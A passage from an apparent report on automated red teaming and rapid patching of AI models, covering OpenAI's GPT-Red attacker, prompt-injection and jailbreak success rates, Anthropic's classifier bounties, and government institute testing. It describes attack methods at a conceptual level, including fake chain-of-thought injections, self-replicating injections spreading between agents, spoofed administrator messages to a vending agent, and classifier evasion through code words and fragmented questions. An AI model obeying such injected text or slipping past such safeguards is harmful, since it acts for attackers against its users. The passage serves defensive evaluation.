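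Getting varied attacks was harder. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, had already found that automated attackers tended to be either varied or effective, and rarely both. Their solution was to generate a diverse set of goals first and handle effectiveness in a separate step. Early versions of GPT-Red had the same problem. An attacker that faced a single defender often settled on one narrow type of attack.

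Using many defenders with different strengths helped. In one test the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of a particular target. The result also suggests that developers should repeat the search for each new model, since attacks that worked on the last one may miss the new one's weak points.

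Automated attackers learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one exercise, the defender had instructions never to use Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The published success rates therefore include some cases that are hardly vulnerabilities.

### What GPT-Red broke

GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a replica of a public prompt injection competition held in 2025, using scenarios it had not trained on. It found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human competitors, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

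Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to test its drafts on the target and keep revising them. Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, without any special training in attacks. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack with no access to the target, it did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could query the target. The reason for GPT-Red's lead may not matter to a developer, which can supply as many queries as it likes. But as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is a better attacker than people in general, because humans may come up with scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would not consider.

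The test on a vending machine was smaller but more realistic. Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. It got an expensive item marked down to $0.50, had Vendy order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

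This is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulator can work on a real product. But it covers only one product, and an outsider would have had to build the simulator first. The attack faked details that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Ordinary code that checks who sent a message would probably stop it, even if the model treated the message as genuine. New safeguards were still being tested when OpenAI published the result.

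A third test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten attempts to steal data through a coding agent. The two did equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. So GPT-Red's training probably matters most against well-defended targets, and a developer with weaker defences could find many weaknesses by using an ordinary model as the attacker.

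### How much harder GPT-5.6 became to attack

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks to train GPT-5.6. The clearest improvement was against "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. In these attacks, hostile text imitates the reasoning a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), and the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. The attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the newer model.

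This is a large effect on a serious class of attack. OpenAI knew about this class and had trained against it, so the result mainly shows that the patch worked. Some of the improvement may also come from the many other differences between the two models.

OpenAI's most quoted figure is 0.05%, the share of GPT-Red's direct injections that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. By 2026 OpenAI used "prompt injection" for both indirect attacks, like the email in the Atlas example, and direct ones, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal a secret PIN. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often as the direct ones. The indirect rate is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let an agent read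 their email.

Even that number comes from tests with GPT-Red, the attacker that helped to train the model. OpenAI did measure these rates on tasks held out of training, and GPT-Red could query its target and revise its attacks, which makes the test harder than a replay of old prompts. However, GPT-Red had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks, so an attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often.

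Results from other tests of GPT-5.6 vary enormously:

| Attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's injections | The tasks | 0.05% (direct) and 3.77% (indirect) per attempt |
| GPT-Red's injections in the 2025 competition scenarios | The scenarios | Under 4% per attempt |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | The attacks or the type of task | Between 11% and 50% |
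| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | The attackers, though the attacks were old | None |
| Attacks from 2026 contests run by the security company Gray Swan | The attackers | 27.0% within 15 attempts |

The third row is the most useful for judging a patch. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one set of tasks from each area, and the whole area of coding agents, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. The researchers deliberately chose very strong attacks, so an ordinary user would see a much lower failure rate. But GPT-5.6 failed on at least 11% of the attacks in these tests, compared with 0.05% in another set, so it has not become robust in general.

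The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for a competition in 2025 and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6. Older tests with fixed attacks have the same defect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to the model, found that Sol resisted every known attack hidden in connected apps such as email. But GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8% of them, even though GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. A developer who relied on the old test would have concluded that almost nothing was left to fix.

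Training a model to resist one type of attack probably doesn't automatically make it resistant to others. In the same report, the August versions of GPT-5.6 did about as well as their predecessors against jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. OpenAI was still revising this test and asked readers to treat the results as provisional. But the lack of improvement makes sense if, as Wallace and colleagues write, GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, on images and on attacks over several turns.

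OpenAI also checked for side effects. It says GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and the improvement did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

### Results on GPT-6

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacker, up from 96.23% for the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections, so that test can measure almost no further progress.

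Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally hard, the chance per attempt is about 2.1% for Sol (1 − (1 − 0.270)^(1/15) ≈ 0.021) and 0.6% for Astra. This improvement of about 3.5-fold is much smaller than the 18-fold improvement in the GPT-Red figures.

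This calculation rests on crude assumptions, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, which may have helped it. Still, the comparison suggests that tests using a developer's own attacker overstate progress several times over. It also suggests that much of the progress is real, since a 3.5-fold reduction against other people's attacks in a few months is substantial. However, the contest attacks were fixed, and an attacker who could adapt to Astra would presumably do better.

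OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with some adaptive attackers that it had kept out of training. These attackers probed the model over several turns and adjusted to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI calls this promising evidence that the robustness generalises, because these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. This is the right kind of test, although it covers only attackers that OpenAI built.

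Not every model in the family improved as much. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports second-hand that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. If OpenAI used the same test as before, Sol's failure rate fell only from 3.77% to 2.87%, and Luna's rose from 2.94% to 4.20%. A patch that works on a company's best model may do much less for the other models its customers use.

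### A new class of attack

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found "self-replicating" prompt injections, which spread from one agent to another like a computer worm. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, describes the simplest case. A user asks an agent to answer an email and book a training session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email. The agent does both, so its reply carries the same instructions to the next person or agent that reads it. In other cases the injection copied itself into files or Slack messages.

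OpenAI had seen this kind of worm only in simulated environments and had no sign of a real incident. It learned of a dangerous class of attack before any known criminal had used it, which looks like a success for automated attackers, though the idea of a worm came from OpenAI's researchers. They added a training goal that an injection must make its target repeat the injection where others could read it, and GPT-Red then found ways to do this.

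The repair was also slow by the standards of rapid patching. OpenAI found these injections in June, while training GPT-5.6, and said in September that it was including self-replication among the attacks used to train future models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that outside commentators also wanted companies to limit which agents can write and send things. A company can do that without waiting for a new model.

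### Automated attackers for jailbreaks and at other developers

OpenAI also searches automatically for universal jailbreaks. The security company Penligent reports that the search for GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent, which would take a single chip about 80 years. One of the jailbreaks it found scored 83.0% on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, when OpenAI disabled its blocking system. With the system on, the jailbreak scored 10.0%, and then zero after OpenAI added further protections. Penligent points out that this doesn't mean every unknown attack would now fail.

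In a later post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI said that it had strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.6 with classifiers that read the model's internal signals, and had widened their coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated red teaming. Automated attackers can therefore help developers make faster repairs, such as updating classifiers, as well as slower ones that require retraining the model.

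Anthropic has used an automated attack tool called Shade to measure how well its models resist prompt injection. The AI security site Superalign reproduces the results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

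The attempts were far from independent. If each had a 17.8% chance of success regardless of the others, at least one in 200 would succeed almost every time. The actual figure was 78.6%, which means that the tool failed on some tasks no matter what it tried. This is encouraging for developers, because it means some situations are harder to attack and they could study why.

The difference between the two environments is larger than the effect of the safeguards, so giving an agent a narrower job may do more than patching it, at least for this model. The Anthropic figures are not comparable with OpenAI's because the attackers, tasks and rules differ. Google has also trained its Gemini models against automated prompt injections.

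### Whether defenders can outspend attackers

Developers who train automated attackers hope to search for weaknesses harder than any outsider can. OpenAI bases this hope on its access to the inside of its models, its knowledge of its own defences, and its computing power. Developers can also attack a model before anyone else can use it. They can then train the model on whatever they find, and a single training run protects every user.

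The GPT-Red experiments support part of this argument. Attackers did better with more queries and more training, so more computing power leads to more discoveries. Defenders trained against stronger attackers became more robust, so the discoveries are useful. At a hypothetical $1.50 per chip-hour, an outsider would need about $1 million to match the jailbreak search for GPT-5.6. That is far too much for an amateur working alone, but not for a government or a large criminal group.

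However, an outsider doesn't need to match the developer's spending, because they need only one serious weakness that the developer missed. If there are few weaknesses and the developer searches thoroughly, its larger budget should let it find them first. If there are a great many, both sides can keep finding new ones for a long time with little overlap, and the developer's search gives much less protection. It isn't clear from GPT-Red's training which of these is true. OpenAI says that scaling up the training exposed new threats to existing models, but also made its models much more robust to those threats.

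Outsiders can also automate the search for weaknesses. GPT-5.5, an ordinary product, roughly matched the human competitors without special training. Someone with access to a capable model and a target to query could run a cheaper version of the same search. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that its skills don't reach attackers, but the method is now public. Keeping the model secret delays attackers, though probably for less time as downloadable models improve.

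A larger budget also doesn't help with attacks that nobody at the company thought to include. During training, GPT-Red could change only one tool response or a small set of files. A real attacker might plant hostile text on several websites and rely on the agent to read more than one of them. OpenAI can relax this limit, just as it added the goal of self-replication, but someone has to see the need first.

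Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security raised a more basic objection in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), saying that red teaming and AI-based searches can catch obvious failures but don't fix the underlying problem. Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. Eriksen was commenting on Atlas months before GPT-Red, and the failures GPT-Red has since found were often far from obvious. But the point about limits still holds, because a proper check on administrators would have protected Vendy's maker better than a model that was harder to fool.

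A developer can both restrict an agent's powers and train it against attacks. Automated search for attacks is most valuable where restrictions would make the product useless, as with an assistant whose whole job is to read and answer email.

Developers could measure whether they find weaknesses before outsiders do. For each weakness that outsiders report, a company could check whether its own automated attacker had already found it, and publish the share it had found. OpenAI has reported only the reverse, that its Atlas attacker found strategies that people had not. In the one case where the timing is known, another research group independently discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time as GPT-Red, according to Wallace and colleagues.

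## Evidence from red teams, bounty hunters and government institutes

OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human competitors at prompt injection, but it could try only the kinds of attack OpenAI chose. Outsiders choose their own attacks, so developers pay them to break safeguards, and some let government institutes test a model before release. These tests are probably the best public evidence of how well repaired systems resist skilled people. They are easy to misread, because testers who find almost nothing may be less skilled than the next group.

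### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published test results for two generations of a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude used these rules to write many artificial questions and answers, both permitted and forbidden. The researchers translated them into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two safety classifiers on the results. One classifier screened the user's prompt, and the other screened the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off partway. Sharma and colleagues point out that a developer who learns of a new threat can change the rules and generate new training data from them.

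For the first human test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people made serious attempts, which Anthropic defined as at least 15 queries with at least three blocked. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded. However, this version was a prototype that refused too many harmless queries to be a practical product, and jailbreaks are much easier to prevent when a system can be that strict.

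Anthropic then made a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. Some of the prompts imitated attacks on classifiers, but the test didn't include attackers who adjust after a failure, as a person would.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge to get an AI model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it. Of these, 339 got an answer to at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to get past the last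 question. The other two did not meet the criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

The most successful participants used ciphers, role play, innocent substitutes for alarming words, and prompt injection. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough to count. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but most people ran it again. Anthropic estimates that these errors affected 0.26% of outcomes, too few to matter much.

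Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Someone trying to make a weapon has no grader, and can only check an answer by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate people who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers after someone broke through them. These responses would plausibly make an attack harder, but the challenge provides no evidence that they would, because nobody tried to patch anything during it. A contest in which the developer could respond would be a much better test of rapid patching.

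### Reading the question with the answer

Cunningham and colleagues continued to test this design and found two kinds of attack that got through. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. The input classifier detects only fragments. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in metaphors or in code words set up in the prompt, and the output classifier does not receive the prompt.

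The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. This required no new training, because they simply gave the existing input classifier the answer as well. They could have collected examples of each trick, generated variations of them and retrained both classifiers, but attackers would presumably have responded with new code words.

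This was a structural repair because it closed the gap between the two classifiers that both kinds of attack had exploited. In principle, it covers code words that nobody has thought of yet. But the classifier may not recognize every disguise, and testers did find ways past it.

To reduce the compute used by the exchange classifier, the researchers tried a two-stage cascade. A model about a third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic and passed on roughly a tenth of it for a second check. The small model could have a low threshold for flagging traffic, since a false alarm led to that check rather than a refusal.

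In the final version, which the researchers call production-grade, a linear probe of the model's internal signals does the first screening. If ψ is the list of numbers that the model computes internally at a given token, the probe calculates a score

*z* = *w*·ψ + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant, both learned from examples. A high *z* means that the conversation is probably harmful. The model has already computed ψ in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing.

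The probe is hard to train because each example has only one label, for the whole conversation, and a harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a high harm score too. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm score was highest, which lets it score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not get an answer flagged. On old red-team attacks, the probe did better with both changes than with either one alone.

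When the probe flags a conversation, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tend to make different mistakes, which makes the combination harder to fool than either part. The combination also did better than two ordinary classifiers combined on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. They had chosen the weights using the same exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

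This is the system that refused 0.05% of live traffic. According to Anthropic, it would add about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic then paid people to attack each version, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Testers tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

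| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

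Four of the 13 attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. (The company's summary of the research mentions only one universal jailbreak of the old system, from a bounty programme.) One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours of work. Bounty hunters found no attack that did so against the cascade or the production-grade system. They spent about 1,736 hours on the production-grade system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

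### What one find in 198,000 queries is worth

The measured rate for the final system is less than a third of the old system's rate. But a rate calculated from one find is very uncertain, so the interval in the table is wide.

This range assumes that finds occur independently and at a steady rate. Let λ be the expected number of finds in 198,000 queries. The chance of no finds is then e^−λ, and the chance of exactly one is λe^−λ. The lowest plausible λ gives a 2.5% chance of at least one find, so 1 − e^−λ = 0.025 and λ ≈ 0.025. The highest gives a 2.5% chance of at most one find, so e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ ≈ 5.57. Dividing both by 198 gives roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 finds per thousand queries.

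The top of that range is above the old system's measured rate of 0.0187. If the two systems were equally hard to break, at most one of their 14 combined finds would fall in the new system by chance about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier. Anthropic's claim that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half may well be true, but it depends on two finds.

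The evidence is clearer when results from the three newer systems are pooled, since all of them process the prompt and answer together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the designs were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur only about 4% or 5% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the structural repair worked. There is almost no evidence that the production-grade system is harder to break than the cascade, because a difference as large as the one observed would appear by chance about half the time. Its main advantage is that it is much cheaper.

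The test conditions also changed between rounds. The classifiers protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this makes little difference. From the cascade onwards, testers could practise on sample questions using the marking scheme, and they earned more for attacks that worked on every question. Half the target questions were also new. Better-prepared testers would probably find more vulnerabilities per query, in which case the table understates the improvement, but nobody knows how much harder or easier the new questions were.

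If *n* independent attempts each have a chance *p* of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers find nothing, setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest success rate that is still plausible. No attack got the production-grade system to answer all eight questions in 198,000 queries, so the rate of such attacks could be as high as 3/198,000, or 0.015 per thousand. The old system's measured rate was four in 695,000, or about 0.006 per thousand. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still have been about a 37% chance of all four successes occurring on the old one.

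The cascade better illustrates what goes wrong. Bounty hunters made 569,000 queries without finding an attack that answered all eight questions, so the shortcut gives an upper limit of about one in 190,000. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The arithmetic was correct, but the limit applied only to the kind of queries bounty hunters make, and the experts used a different approach.

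The assumption of independence also fails for skilled testers, because they learn from each refusal. In the public challenge, all four complete passes came in the last two of seven days. If a pass had been equally likely at any time, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted better testers or made existing ones try harder, but practice probably explains much of the late success.

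On the other hand, a thousand small variations on an idea that can't work provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks would. Some of the queries may not have been attacks at all, because the researchers counted everything sent by users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A user could pass that threshold while using the free access mostly for other things.

Counting sustained efforts might be more sensible than counting queries. The one successful attack took 30 hours, and 1,736 hours is about 58 efforts of that length. One success in 58 is 1.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 9%. This calculation is very crude, because testers did not divide their time into equal blocks and the 30 hours is the tester's own estimate, but the result is easier to relate to a real threat than a rate per thousand queries. If 20 people of similar skill each spent 30 hours on the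 system, there would be around a 29% chance that at least one of them would find a high-risk vulnerability, which they could then share with everyone else.

### What two government institutes found in OpenAI's products

Government testers can probe a system more deeply than bounty hunters because companies give them access they would not give the public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two such collaborations, one with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and one with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

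In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find two new security flaws, and at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hostile material takes control of what the agent does. Under certain circumstances, the combination would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time.

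OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report, which is about as fast as patching gets. The type of flaw probably helped. The attack was a chain that included ordinary software faults, so engineers could stop it by repairing one of them, even if the agent could still be hijacked. OpenAI did not publish which part of the chain it fixed. A quick fix of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a company could fix a weakness in a model's behaviour equally quickly.

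AISI's work was slower. From May 2025, it looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

OpenAI gave the testers its internal policies on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the AI monitors that decide what to block, and versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails. It could also switch off individual protections so that AISI could attack the rest separately. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Several reports concerned configuration faults that let harmful material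 in or out without any moderation, and classifier training would not have fixed those faults.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques, and developing it triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker working from a single account would therefore probably have lost it before finishing. However, OpenAI had turned off account bans so that AISI could work efficiently, so the test didn't show how an attacker would cope with them. A patient attacker could spread the work over many accounts, or practise on a similar model elsewhere.

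It is also hard to infer from AISI's success what outsiders could do. AISI had access to the monitor's reasoning, which helps enormously in finding its mistakes, and criminals don't have that access. This makes the tests more useful to a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but it also means they overstate how quickly equally skilled criminals would succeed.

### How long an expert needs

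AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Whether a system can be broken is therefore no longer an informative question, and AISI instead measures how long an expert takes to break it.

AISI's best-known comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart. A red teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that got the older system to answer requests related to biological misuse. Doing the same on the newer system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

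AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the attacks got the models to comply, which does not show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them. The comparison also covers only one pair of systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Seven hours of work would deter a casual user, but hardly a group planning to spend months on a weapon.

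Rapid patching may explain part of the 40-fold increase, since it would have closed off publicly known techniques like those that broke the older system. But AISI attributes the general progress to several changes, including new kinds of safety training, additional real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The published figures do not separate the effects of these changes.

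Outside biology, progress has been much more limited. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The talk attributed this difference to companies' investment in defending a few subjects. AISI also found large differences between companies, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Models with downloadable weights were particularly hard to defend.

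More capable models are not automatically harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can be easier to exploit if it can interpret a code or language that a weaker monitor can't.

Models seem harder to safeguard against misuse in computer hacking than in biology. In April 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden material for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. A few months later, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the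 model's hacking ability intact, whereas disguising a request usually makes a model less capable.

There is no sign of a 40-fold improvement between these two models. The comparison is rough, because "often within hours" is not a measurement, and AISI's team had become more experienced and had extensive access to the workings of GPT-5.6's safeguards. But the result is what one would expect if each repair stopped the reported jailbreak without making the next one much harder to find.

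One reason for the difference between subjects is that security professionals legitimately ask for many of the same things as criminals. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to block without harming legitimate work when similar requests have fewer innocent uses. OpenAI's monitoring figures for GPT-5.6 fit this. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI found that its monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the hacking ones, though the two sets may not be equally difficult.

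Human hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program does most of the searching, the number of queries and the cost of computing matter more than the hours an expert spends. The number of queries would be especially useful to know, since a search that needs many queries gives the developer more opportunities to notice it.

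### Whether outsiders checked the final repair

A developer who fixes a reported jailbreak can replay it to confirm that it fails, but a more useful test is for the person who found it to try to get it working again. Two system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with their models) show how difficult it can be to fit in this second test before release.

After AISI reported its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem, and OpenAI launched the model without that check. Other outside red teams had also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had found and verified. This result shows that the repairs stopped those attacks, but not how long AISI would have needed to find a new jailbreak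 or whether it could have revived its old one with small changes.

AISI and OpenAI did more retesting with GPT-5.6, over several rounds. Each new round also tested the repairs from the previous one, and AISI still found universal hacking jailbreaks every time. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI did not report another AISI round on the launched version.

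Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, starting on June 3. They too could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. This gives a much rosier impression on its own than alongside AISI's results, because it covers only the attacks testers found, while AISI's forecast was about attacks not yet found. OpenAI does not dispute the forecast. It describes jailbreaks as an endemic problem for AI models, and it kept both outside testing and a rapid response team going after release.

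In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's collection of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell nearly fivefold. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and classifiers provide further protection. OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation as evidence that Astra is more robust. However, tests on a collection of jailbreaks can't show how many hours a determined expert would need to find one outside it.

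Anthropic's published results for its production-grade classifiers have a similar gap. The results come from the bounty programme, but experts outside that programme broke the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report how long any of them needed to break the final one.

A good retest would use the exact version that customers will get. Configuration faults caused trouble both in AISI's work on GPT-5 and in its attempt to verify GPT-5.5, and Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound. The testers would replay the old attack, spend some time trying to repair it, and then start afresh and record how long a new one took to develop. GPT-5.5 already had a figure of six hours for comparison. If a new universal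 jailbreak had taken sixty hours, that would have been strong evidence that the updates stopped more than the reported attack. Another six-hour result would have shown OpenAI that they probably hadn't. The retest would have taken a few days of expert time, plus whatever the company loses by leaving the final version unchanged for that long.

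## Cases of flaws fixed after release

Fixing a flaw after release involves many more people than the engineers who write the patch. Other departments have to cooperate, customers may lose features they rely on, and a government may have its own view of how urgent the problem is. Public records of a few recent repairs show how much time this adds.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations it trusted to use it for defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards were supposed to block access to the model's dangerous hacking abilities.

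In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it expected customers to dislike this.

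Within about two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern.

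On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. They were offline by 10 p.m., a little over three days after the launch. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

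Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday, but these had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

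### The dispute over how serious the flaw was

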